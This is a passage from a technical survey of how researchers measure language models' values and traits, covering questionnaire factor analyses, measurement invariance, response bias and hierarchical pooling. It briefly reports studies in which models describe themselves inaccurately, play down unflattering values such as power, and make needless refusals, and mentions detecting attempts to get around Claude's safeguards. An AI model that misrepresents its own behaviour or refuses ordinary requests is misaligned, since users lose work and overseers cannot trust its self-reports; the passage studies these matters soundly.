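Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translation test can show whether labels change with the language, but not whether Sonnet 4.6 labels its own replies differently from Opus's. The results' match with the models' reputations is also weak support, because many of those impressions came from Anthropic's staff or launch post. It would be better to have people or another developer's model relabel a sample from each model and see whether the models' positions change.

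### One component in 45 questionnaires

A study of three models from one developer can't show how models differ in general. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models from many developers in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026). The questionnaires covered personality, emotion, well-being and values, and one was a survey of Schwartz's values. Models saw one item at a time and replied with a number. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting 50-by-45 table.

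The first component explained 47.1% of the variance and the second 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, chance correlations among only 50 models would still produce a first component of roughly 8%, so chance clearly does not explain this one. But each questionnaire was scored by its own leading factor or component rather than its published scale. If one habit of answering affects every questionnaire, all 45 scores will tend to reflect it. The 47.1% is therefore the share of variance in these scores, and the share in the individual answers could be much lower.

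Plisiecki and colleagues call it the "Pinocchio dimension" because high-scoring models more readily agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience. They asked three psychology interns, who did not know the hypothesis, to rate what each of 300 items was about. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and items that make a respondent look good tended to correlate negatively (−0.41). Six such properties together explained 22.1% of the variation in how items correlate with the component, so most of that variation is still unexplained.

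When the researchers told models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items. A score built from those items correlated with the component at 0.86. This supports the idea that models differ in what they claim about themselves, but some of the correlation arises because both scores use the same original answers. A general response bias could instead explain the result.

A model's score on a values survey may largely repeat its score on a survey of anxiety or mindfulness, which is a problem for estimating values. Half of the 45 scores had an absolute correlation of at least 0.73 with the component. Models from the same developer can also score very differently. On a scale where the 50 models ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, so an average for "Gemini" would not describe either model.

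### Five factors built for language models

One response is to write items about things that models do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 such items, about behaviors such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Models from 17 developers each answered every item 30 times. The factor analysis gave each model's repeated answers a combined weight of one, so that each model counted as one respondent. It used the 240 items with a rating scale and kept 100 of them, grouped into five factors.

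The factors were almost identical in the first and second 15 runs, with cosine similarities of at least 0.957 between the loadings. This was a fairly easy test, because the same 25 models produced both halves. A harder test was to drop each developer's models in turn and repeat the analysis. Most factors changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the similarity for the verbosity factor fell to 0.611, because those models had largely defined it.

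Contreras then checked whether models behave as they describe themselves. Each model wrote five replies to each of 20 ordinary requests. Three language models judged all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Factor | What high scorers report | Self-report and human ratings | Judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapting, structuring, engaging | 0.18 | 0.59 |
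| Deference | staying in scope, withholding judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | original, confident opinions | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

On average, self-reports correlated with human ratings at only 0.09. Noise in the ratings lowers these correlations, but Contreras estimates that correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 were still possible. The mismatch was most striking for guardedness. People and judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict these ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

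With 25 models and 20 requests, the result for any one factor is uncertain, and even the 0.40 for verbosity has a confidence interval that includes zero. The questionnaire format may also be part of the problem. When models chose between courses of action in short scenarios instead of rating statements, their ranking on the same traits was unrelated to their questionnaire ranking (an average correlation of −0.07). Still, axes can be very stable but a poor guide to how models treat users.

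The results also raise the possibility that Anthropic's labels, which Claude assigned, are biased. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated with the model judges' ratings at 0.53 but with human ratings at only 0.18, even though no judge rated its own developer's models. This was one significant result among several comparisons, so it is only suggestive. But if language models share a bias about what makes a good assistant, labelling with another developer's model instead of Claude would not remove it. Having people check the labels would be more convincing.

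### Axes taken from people

Researchers can also take the axes from human answers and see where models fall on them. Zheng, Ren and colleagues did this in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) with a *Q-sort*, in which a respondent sorts statements into columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column holds a fixed number of statements, so nobody can rate everything as important. Thirty-five people in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns. Twelve models (three each from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families) ranked the same statements, and the researchers used a fixed rule to convert the ranks into columns.

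In a Q-sort, the factor analysis groups people who sort alike, so each factor is a shared viewpoint. The researchers found three, which they named Empathic Protection (represented by 22 people), Civic Decency (eight) and Liberty & Accountability (five). Each viewpoint has an idealised sort, so every statement has three coordinates, one per viewpoint. Together, these coordinates form a map of the statements. The researchers made a similar map for each model from ten repeated sorts, rotated the two maps to match as closely as possible, and correlated the coordinates.

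GPT-5.1 had the best match, with a score of 0.372. A second measure, which compares the distances between statements, never exceeded 0.176. Zheng and colleagues treat such scores as a measure of how closely a model's organisation of values resembles the human one.

A map built from ten repeats shows how a model's sorts differ from one another but leaves out the priorities they share, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first. A model that gives the same order every time has no map, so the scores for Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B are undefined. The least consistent models tended to match people best, which is strange for a measure of values. Among the nine models with a score at temperature 0, the rank correlation between consistency and match with people is −0.75.

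In a simpler comparison that avoids this problem, Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average sort with the three human viewpoints and kept the best match. The median was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. These correlations are also low, but that may reflect the task as much as the models' values. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average sorts under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. This instability limits how closely the model's sorts can match any human viewpoint.

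### Human axes or model axes

Readers already understand human axes, which also allow comparisons with people and don't change when a new model comes out. But these axes may miss what distinguishes models. After correction for multiple tests, none of the five factors that Contreras found remained significantly correlated with any of the Big Five, the standard traits of human personality. Huang and colleagues note that few human frameworks include values such as "logical coherence", which matter a good deal for an assistant. Human axes depend on a sample too, and five people are a weak basis for an axis of liberty and accountability.

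Axes derived from models fit the models better, but they depend on which models are in the pool and how many versions of each brand it includes. Anthropic's axes come from three Claude models, so a value that differs between Claude and Grok but hardly varies among those three could not define an axis. A value that every model expresses equally cannot appear on any axis, however important it is. For example, if all models refused to help with fraud, the axes would not show honesty about money, even though it might be their most dependable value.

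Rare values are easy to lose for a similar reason. Helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, has a variance p(1 − p) of 0.18. Three quarters of the values Huang and colleagues found each appeared in less than 0.04% of conversations, so their variance is at most 0.0004, about 450 times smaller. Rescaling the columns removes this imbalance, but in a sample the size of Anthropic's, the correlations for such a value would be based on only about 120 conversations. The rarest values include "dominance" and "amorality", which helped Huang and colleagues find attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. An analyst who cares about such values should count them separately rather than expect them to appear on an axis.

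Researchers must also decide whether to recalculate the model axes when a new model arrives. Recalculating them changes the position of every older model, even those whose behaviour has stayed the same. Keeping the old axes preserves the comparison, but they won't capture a new kind of difference. Researchers can detect such a difference by calculating how much of the new model's variation the old axes capture. If the axes captured 15% for the earlier models but capture only 5% for the new one, its positions on them summarise its values poorly.

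## Checking that the scale means the same for every model

Comparing two models' scores on common axes and a shared rating scale is fair only if equal scores reflect equal values. Two models might both average 4 out of 5 on statements in favour of honesty, one because it favours honesty strongly and the other because it gives almost any statement a 4.

*Measurement invariance* rules this out. It holds when two respondents with the same underlying value have the same distribution of answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, state it in a form that goes back to the psychometrician William Meredith:

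F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the answers, ξ for the underlying value, g for the group a respondent belongs to, and F for the distribution. Among respondents with the same underlying value, the distribution of answers must be the same in every group. When the respondents are language models, each model can be its own group.

### What each grade of invariance permits

Researchers rarely test the whole condition at once. They usually assume that the answer to item i follows a straight line,

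X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

and check its parts. The loading λ_i and the noise ε_i are as in factor analysis, and the added term, the *intercept* α_i, is the expected answer when ξ is zero. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe three grades, each of which adds a requirement to the last.

| Grade | What must match between groups | What an analyst may compare |
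|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations, such as how far a change of task moves the value |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels |

Suppose model B answers every honesty item one point higher than model A would if it valued honesty equally. Their loadings match, but their intercepts differ. If A's average rises from 3.0 to 3.4 when it acts for a user instead of advising one, and B's rises from 4.0 to 4.4, the change of role affected both equally. But B's higher scores are not evidence that it values honesty more. Ranking the two models has the same problem because it also compares their averages, even though GYROval's ranks held up better than its levels.

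To test a grade, an analyst fits the equation to every group, forces the relevant parameters to be equal across groups, and checks how much worse the fit becomes. This requires many respondents in each group, and a language model is arguably just one. To get many respondents from each model, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer a personality test as many different personas. Without personas, the answers varied too little to analyse. The five-factor structure found in people did not appear in any of the three models, so the test failed even the configural grade between people and models. These models are long out of date, and answers given in character may reveal little about a model's own leanings, but the method still requires artificial variation in the answers.

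With forced choices, the Bradley–Terry model recovers only the ratio of a preference to the noise around it, so an erratic language model has lower loadings than a steady one. The two then fail the metric grade, so an analyst cannot safely compare even the changes in their strengths.

### Why identical questions are not enough

A fixed question panel gives every model the same items, but models may still differ in how their values translate into answers. Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with MMLU, which contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal questions would raise a model's average a good deal, though few people would say its general intelligence had risen. A value scale has the same weakness. If a developer trains a model heavily on honesty about medical diagnoses, its score will rise on any honesty scale with many medical items, even if it is no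 more honest about anything else.

Response bias can break invariance even when training has not favoured particular items. In the experiments from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree both with statements describing an extravert and with statements describing an introvert. A test with only extravert statements would have scored them as extraverted.

### Response bias in 56 models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated how much of the difference between models comes from such habits. They tested 46 open-weight models and 10 proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They used 29 instruments, none of which measured values. Five came from a 300-item inventory of the Big Five personality traits, and the other 24 were questionnaires and tasks about risk preference,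 such as choosing between lotteries.

Their method depends on the direction of the items. Agreeing with a *forward-keyed* item, such as "I worry about things" on a neuroticism scale, raises the score. Agreeing with a *reverse-keyed* item, such as "I keep my cool", lowers it. Meyer and colleagues write model i's answer to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the model's trait, b_i is its response bias, and ε_ij is noise. The key k_j is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Leaving out noise, a model's average answer is θ + b on forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. The trait moves these two averages in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. Across models, their covariance is therefore

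Cov(forward, reverse) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

Respondents differ mainly in the trait if the correlation ρ is negative, and mainly in bias if it is positive. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the combined variance.

| Big Five inventory | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of variation attributed to bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |

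The signs are opposite on all five traits. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74, or a share of about 78% to 87%. Misread negations do not explain the result either, because dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain negations hardly changed it.

Some models were biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against sycophancy (a trained habit of pleasing the user) as the cause, since sycophancy should push models towards agreement. They do not know what the cause is.

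Bias was weaker in the more capable models. On an index covering 14 instruments, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open-weight ones 0.48, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The human figure understates how biased individuals are, because averaging thousands of people cancels many of their biases as well as their noise. Compared with the median individual, proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. These figures are rough because there were only ten proprietary models. Size alone made little difference among the open-weight models, where its correlation with absolute bias was between −0.14 and −0.25 and never significant.

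The study also undermines the common argument that a scale must be measuring something real if its items agree. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this agreement, was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good to excellent. On balanced instruments, it fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and agreement between items was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

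The 81–90% figure is not the share of bias in a model's final personality score, which depends on how many items are reverse-keyed. If a fraction p of the items are reverse-keyed, the usual scoring gives θ + (1 − 2p)b. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so only a tenth of the bias remains in the score. By the study's estimates, bias would account for about 5% of the variance in that score, ignoring noise, but about 84% if every item were forward-keyed. The paper's title therefore fits one-sided instruments much better than balanced ones. Even so, the near-zero agreement on balanced instruments suggests that removing the bias may leave little consistent trait to measure.

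These percentages don't necessarily apply to values, because the bias index was much higher for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30), and Meyer and colleagues leave open how other domains would compare. A researcher with a value questionnaire that contains both kinds of item could calculate the same correlation in a few minutes.

### Two models in the wrong order

Suppose two models rate statements about honesty from 1 to 5. Model A has a trait of 3.5 and no bias. Model B has a trait of 3.0 and a bias of +1.

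| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer to forward-keyed items | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Average answer to reverse-keyed items | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Score from forward-keyed items alone | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Score from balanced items | 3.5 | 3.0 |

On forward-keyed items alone, B looks half a point more honest than A. Balanced items recover the traits because half the difference between the two averages cancels the bias:

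estimated trait = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

This gives 3 + (3.5 − 2.5)/2 = 3.5 for A and 3 + (4.0 − 4.0)/2 = 3.0 for B, which reverses the order.

Pooling the two models does not solve the problem. Their forward-keyed average is 3.75, while their true average is 3.25. The error of 0.5 is the average of the two biases, and it disappears only if the biases cancel. If we add a model C with a trait of 3.25 and a bias of −1, it scores 2.25 on forward-keyed items. The pooled average becomes (3.5 + 4.0 + 2.25)/3 = 3.25, which matches the three models' true average, although the scores of B and C are each wrong by a full point.

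Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, so some will probably cancel out in a large and varied panel. But if the biases centre on +0.3, the average will still be 0.3 too high, even with a thousand models. Biases that cancel out in the average also still affect the spread between models. If bias made up 84% of the variance, as on the neuroticism scale, forward-keyed scores would make models look 2.5 times as far apart as they are.

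If response bias raises a model's scores for honesty, kindness and loyalty by the same amount, the order of those values within the model does not change. This kind of bias is mostly a problem for comparisons between models, and for any pooled level based on them.

### When different question formats can be merged

An analyst may also want to combine formats, for instance by averaging a model's ratings with its forced choices and the values in its free text. The scale then has to mean the same across formats within a single model. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested this on 35 configurations of open-weight models, of which 20 had been tuned to follow instructions and 15 were base models. They used 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including the 3,000 dilemmas behind LitmusValues. Each model met the same situations in several formats:

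- rating each suggested response on its own, with one of six phrases
- choosing between two suggested responses, in both orders
- writing a free answer
- choosing between that free answer and a suggested response, in both orders

Chetvergov and colleagues set conditions in advance for merging. Each format must give reliable results, with usable answers for at least 80% of the material in every collection. A model's value profile for a situation in one format must resemble its profile for the same situation in another format more than its profile for a random situation. This difference must be statistically significant, appear in at least three of the four collections, and keep its direction when any one collection is left out.

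Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Seventeen configurations gave enough usable answers for an estimate. The typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten configurations, all tuned to follow instructions, passed every check.

The value profiles did not qualify for merging because no configuration reached 80% coverage in all four collections. This was probably in part because the main scoring program found no value in almost half of the free answers. Other programs found values in 96–97% of them, but switching programs would have changed the measurement, since the main program and a standard classifier identified the same leading value only 31% of the time.

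Where estimates were possible, they suggested some agreement between the formats. The median rank correlation between a model's value profiles was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The evidence was too incomplete to confirm that the formats measure the same thing, but it did not show that they measure different things.

In one case, GLM-4.7 gave three different answers depending on how it was asked, and a merged profile that averaged them would describe none of them. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. Its free answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

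All 17 configurations that met the reporting conditions preferred their own free answer to the suggested ones, often overwhelmingly. This could reflect stable values, but it could equally reflect a preference for the model's own phrasing. Option order also affected choices in all 18 configurations that qualified for that test. Ten leaned towards the option listed first and eight towards the one listed second.

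### How the permitted answers change the result

Even within one format, the answers a model is allowed to give can change the conclusion. *Mind the Gap* ranked the 16 LitmusValues twice for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions about which value matters more (stated preferences) and once from choices in dilemmas (revealed preferences), and compared the two rankings. It varied whether models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and dropped these neutral answers before ranking the values.

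| Neutral answers allowed | Match between stated and revealed rankings | Correlation of that match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Varies widely between models | −0.20 |
| In abstract questions only | Markedly higher | 0.58 |
| In both | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the rankings from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A researcher who used only that protocol might conclude that models largely act on their stated values, and that more capable models do so more. Either of the other protocols would have suggested otherwise. (The correlations with capability come from 16 models, and only the 0.58 is statistically significant.)

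Dropping the neutral answers probably explains much of this. In abstract questions, this removes weak preferences, so the ranking is based on strong ones. When models can also be neutral about the dilemmas, too few choices may remain. If a model is neutral on 95% of the 120 pairs of values, only six comparisons remain for ranking all 16 values.

Models also differ greatly in how often they use the neutral options. Some versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, while Llama models mostly still made a choice. Dropping neutral answers therefore causes the same problem as dropping refusals, so it is better to report them as part of the value distribution. Chiu and colleagues used forced choices to measure both stated and revealed rankings, which may partly explain why they found low correlations between the two.

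### The dispute over strict invariance

Survey researchers disagree about how much invariance a comparison needs. The dispute matters for GYROval because its emancipative axis comes from the work of Inglehart and Welzel. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that invariance tests often fail for arithmetic reasons. Answers near the end of a closed scale have little room to vary, so items correlate differently in groups with different averages, even if everyone understands the questions the same way. For example, if 95% of a group agrees with one yes-or-no item and 50% with another, the two items cannot correlate above 0.23.

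Welzel and colleagues add that such failures do not affect how well a measure predicts the outcomes it should. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, had already complained that scholars discard useful measures because the items do not correlate well with each other, even though the measures are strongly linked to expected outcomes.

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) raise three objections. First, statistical methods for ordered answer categories already exist, so answers near the end of a scale are no reason to abandon the tests. Second, Welzel's side treats a value score as something its items add up to, like a price index, rather than as a hidden cause of the answers, without enough justification. Third, checking scores against outcomes already assumes that the scores are comparable between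 groups. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain in their reply, *Against the Mainstream*, that the standard tests cannot distinguish a real difference in meaning from the effect of different averages.

For language models, Welzel's side would allow comparing value scores if the scores predicted behaviour as expected, even if the loadings differed. Meuleman's side would not allow comparing levels until the analyst had shown that the loadings and intercepts matched, or had modelled the differences. Welzel's point about arithmetic applies fairly strongly here, because models often answer an item almost unanimously. The price-index view also suits a modest claim, such as that a model chose the emancipative option on 66% of a stated set of items, because this claim describes those choices without assuming a hidden value. The claim that one model is more emancipative than another in general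 does require that assumption.

Response bias complicates both positions. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, a model with a trait of 3.0 and a bias of +1 gives the same average answers as an unbiased model with a trait of 4.0. The bias shifts every item equally, so a standard invariance test could pass. A check against behaviour could expose the problem, which supports Welzel's position. But if the analyst measures behaviour with another one-sided questionnaire, the same bias will raise both scores and make them correlate, the kind of error Meuleman and colleagues warn about. The safest course is to balance forward- and reverse-keyed items, then compare the scores with behaviour observed in a different format.

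### Balanced items, both orders and a check against behaviour

Balanced keying means writing half the statements so that agreement counts toward a value and the other half so that agreement counts against it. The reversed statements are harder to write for values than for personality traits. For example, the opposite of "honesty matters even when it hurts" might be "it is fine to lie to spare someone's feelings", which also involves kindness. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, reversing the response scale on half the items, but they have not tested it. Reversing the scale on every item did not solve the problem.

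The analyst should report the estimated bias next to the score. As Sühr and colleagues point out, a respondent who gives the same answer to every item scores near the midpoint of a balanced scale. Model B, which averages 4.0 on both kinds of item, might value honesty moderately, or its answers might not depend on what the statements say. Its answers to individual items can help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that responds to the content should agree more with mild statements about honesty than with extreme ones.

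In forced choices, showing the options in both orders serves the same purpose as balanced keying. Analysts can average the results from the two orders or, like Chetvergov and colleagues in their test of own answers, count a preference only if it survives the reversal and score the rest as zero. Reversing the order cancels a preference for the first or second position, but not a tendency to agree with any statement, so a rating questionnaire also needs reverse-keyed items.

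Neither remedy removes the tendency to give answers that sound good. A model that claims to be caring and denies being callous will look consistent however the items are keyed and however it treats users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for this gap between self-description and behavior in eight open-weight models. They gave the models two versions of Schwartz's values questionnaire, with the response scale in both directions. They also calculated the probability each model assigned to replies expressing different values, in response to real requests for advice. A separate study of 681 people had established which values the replies express.

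A model's rankings of the ten values on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 on average, but its questionnaire rankings correlated with the ranking from the replies at only about 0.3. Power ranked higher in the replies than in the longer questionnaire for all eight models, as one would expect if models play down unflattering values when it is obvious what a question is asking about. The materials probably don't explain the low correlation, since people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with. But the replies were ready-made, so the study tests which texts a model assigns high probability to, not what it would write unprompted.

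The match also varied between models. The correlation between the longer questionnaire's ranking and the ranking from the replies was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. With only ten values to rank, chance could explain a gap that large. If the gap held up with more items, the questionnaire would be a reasonable guide to one model and useless for another, so the analyst would have to run the behaviour check separately for every model in the panel.

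## Partial pooling across models and model families

A scale that means the same for every model can still give noisy scores. A model that favours honesty on 16 of 20 items might favour it 80% of the time in general, or it might favour it 65% of the time and have scored higher on these items by chance. The second explanation becomes more likely if most other models fall between 50% and 70%. Partial pooling turns this reasoning into a formula.

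### The shrinkage formula

Assume that the models' true shares follow a bell curve around a group mean μ with variance τ². (This τ has nothing to do with the item effect τ_i in Kriegmair and Wulff's equation.) The observed share y_m of model m differs from its true share by a sampling error with variance s². The best estimate weights the model's own answers and the group mean by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

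estimate = (y_m/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by s²τ² and rearranging gives

estimate = μ + λ(y_m − μ), with λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

So λ is the fraction of the model's distance from the group that the estimate keeps. It ranges from 0 (complete pooling) to 1 (no pooling). Pooling also shrinks the standard error, from s to s√λ.

For example, a group might have a mean of 0.60 and a τ of 0.10, and one of its models might be observed at 0.80. The sampling variance of that observed value is 0.8 × 0.2 divided by the number of items.

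| Items | s | λ | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.93 | 0.785 | 0.027 |

With 20 items, the formula removes almost half of the model's lead over the group. With 200, it removes only 1.5 percentage points. Nicenboim and Vasishth describe the same pattern for Bayesian estimates in general, where prior expectations matter a good deal with sparse data and very little with plentiful data. The formula should count distinct items, because near-identical repeats add almost nothing to the effective sample size.

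Partial pooling therefore changes little on a panel as large as GYROval, but it matters more for rare values. Suppose a value appears in 1% of replies on average, with a τ of half a percentage point, and one model expresses it in 4 of 200 replies. Its observed share is 2%, but λ is only 0.20, so the estimate is 1.2%. Two hundred replies were ample for a common value but give much less information about a rare one. Sparse comparisons, such as the 27 or so contests per value in Tim's rankings, have the same problem.

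The simple version of the formula fails when a model makes the same choice on every item. A model that chose honesty on 20 items out of 20 has an estimated sampling variance of 1 × 0 / 20 = 0, so the formula would not adjust its estimate at all. Analysts avoid this by modelling the counts directly, usually on the log-odds scale.

### A term for each source of variation

A single τ² covers every reason why models might differ. A *hierarchical model*, which estimates the groups and their members together, can separate those reasons. For the answer of model m, from developer d, to item i on repeat k:

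y_imk = μ + a_i + f_d + g_m + h_im + e_imk

This equation follows Kriegmair and Wulff's but splits the model's overall level into f_d for the developer's family and g_m for the model's departure from its family. The interaction h_im is the model's particular reaction to an item. For choices between two options, the terms from μ to h_im set the log odds, and the randomness of the choice replaces e_imk. Each term has its own variance, and each variance affects whether a pooled summary is fair in a different way.

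| Source of variance | What a large variance means | Consequence for a pooled figure |
|---|---|---|
| Item (a) | Some items draw more favourable answers from all models | It depends on the mix of items |
| Family (f) | Developers differ in level | Each developer needs its own figure |
| Model (g) | Models from one developer differ in level | Each model needs its own figure |
| Model by item (h) | Models favour the value on different items | Even one figure per model hides a lot |
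| Repeat (e) | Answers change from run to run | More repeats make it steadier |

The interaction matters most because it shows that models differ in pattern as well as in level. Suppose model E chooses honesty on 90% of medical items and 10% of social ones, while model F does the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind, both average 50%. The family and model variances are zero, so partially pooling the overall levels would make the models look identical, even though they differ by 80 percentage points on each kind of item. The analyst can recover the difference by giving each model separate departures for medical and social items and pooling those instead of the overall levels.

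Estimating the highest-order interaction, h, separately from the noise, e, requires repeats. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how models rate classroom transcripts, has only one rating for each combination of transcript, item, model and prompt, so it reports h and e as a single number. Leaving interactions out of the equation also mixes them with the noise. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits only main effects and warns that the remainder is not pure repeat noise.

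A small model variance can therefore be falsely reassuring. In *AMEL* (2026), which tests how earlier messages in a conversation shift a model's judgements, differences between 12 models account for only 2.6% of the variance and differences between items for 6.6%. The fit has no model-by-item interaction term, so the other 91% or so could include differences in how models react to the same item.

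With five repeats per word, Kriegmair and Wulff could separate the two. To check whether the interaction was systematic, they predicted each model's reactions on one rating scale from reactions on the other 13. A model's own reactions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much as other models' reactions did, so the interaction looks like a stable trait of each model. Their morality scale stood out for a different reason. It had a large response bias, which would show up as differences in level.

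### Seven providers scoring the same texts

*Same Text, Different Numbers* gives a worked example of variance components. Seven models, each from a different provider, scored 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, including sentiment and the integrity of the company's culture. On average, 34.4% of the variance reflected agreement among the models, and 33.4% came from some providers scoring higher than others overall. The remaining 32.2% combined noise with differences between providers that varied by transcript, which can't be separated because each model scored each transcript only once.

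The paper turns these components into two *generalizability coefficients*, which measure how far an average over k providers would hold up with other providers:

G = σ²_text / (σ²_text + σ²_rest/k)

Φ = σ²_text / (σ²_text + σ²_provider/k + σ²_rest/k)

G measures how reliably the scores rank transcripts, and Φ measures how reliable the score levels are. A provider that scores everything high therefore lowers Φ but not G. For integrity, transcripts accounted for 12.8% of the variance, providers for 58.8% and the rest for 28.4%. With seven providers, G is 12.8/(12.8 + 28.4/7) = 0.76, but Φ is only 0.51. Ten of the 13 measures reached the conventional standard of 0.80 on G, and five reached it on Φ.

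Putting other values of k into these formulas is called a *decision study*. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, proposes using one to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. For integrity, nine providers would be enough to rank the transcripts reliably, but measuring the level reliably would take 28.

The variance shares may also go out of date. When the researchers scored 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation between the two providers hardly changed for sentiment (0.91 to 0.92). For a task that involved counting specific words and dividing by the length of the text, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

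In this study the texts are what the researchers want to measure, and the models are the instruments. An estimate of models' values reverses the roles, so the variance between models belongs on top. For n items with K repeats each,

G = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_interaction/n + σ²_repeat/(nK))

where σ²_model includes the family part. This is λ again, with the last two terms as s². The fraction of a model's distance that partial pooling keeps is also the reliability with which the panel ranks models. The formula shows too that p(1 − p)/n slightly overstates s² on a fixed panel. It counts the items' shared effect as noise, although that effect moves the model and the group mean together.

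### Seven models in 63 languages

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, fitted a hierarchical model to the accuracy of seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. They analysed the understanding and reasoning benchmarks separately and found that the variance divided very differently in the two groups.

| Component | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
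| Benchmark by model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model by language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Each model's sensitivity to word splitting | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Everything else | 11.4% | 19.5% |

A model that did well on one understanding benchmark usually did well on the others, so an overall score is informative. On reasoning, a model's score relative to the other models typically shifted by about 12 points between benchmarks, twice the typical gap between a model and the overall average. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that a single reasoning score is misleading.

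The fourth row shows effects that cancel out across models. Models split words into more tokens in some languages than in others. Averaged over the seven models, the number of tokens had no clear effect on reasoning scores. But the effect varied between models by about six points in either direction, and a completely pooled analysis would not have shown this variation.

*DEPART* measures accuracy, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* measures how models score company transcripts. Neither measures the models' own values, so their variance shares don't show how much models differ on honesty or kindness. Scoring a transcript for integrity does resemble classifying the values in a reply, so the poor agreement on integrity scores is a warning for studies that classify free text. The method still applies to values, as does the lesson that a single summary figure can be justified for a set of models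 on one kind of task but not on another.

### Value priorities of 12 models and 25 physicians

Hierarchical analyses of value data are harder to find. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses random effects to analyze models' ratings of moral dilemmas, but only for items and repetitions, not for models. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, include random effects for models. They gave 12 models, each from a different developer, 50 clinical dilemmas that each had two medically reasonable recommendations. Annotations record whether each recommendation promotes, violates or is neutral towards autonomy, beneficence (the patient's best interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Each model answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians each answered every case once.

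Their main analysis estimates each respondent separately. As a check, they fitted all the respondents together:

log odds of option 1 = Σ_v (w_v + u_mv) Δ_iv + a_i

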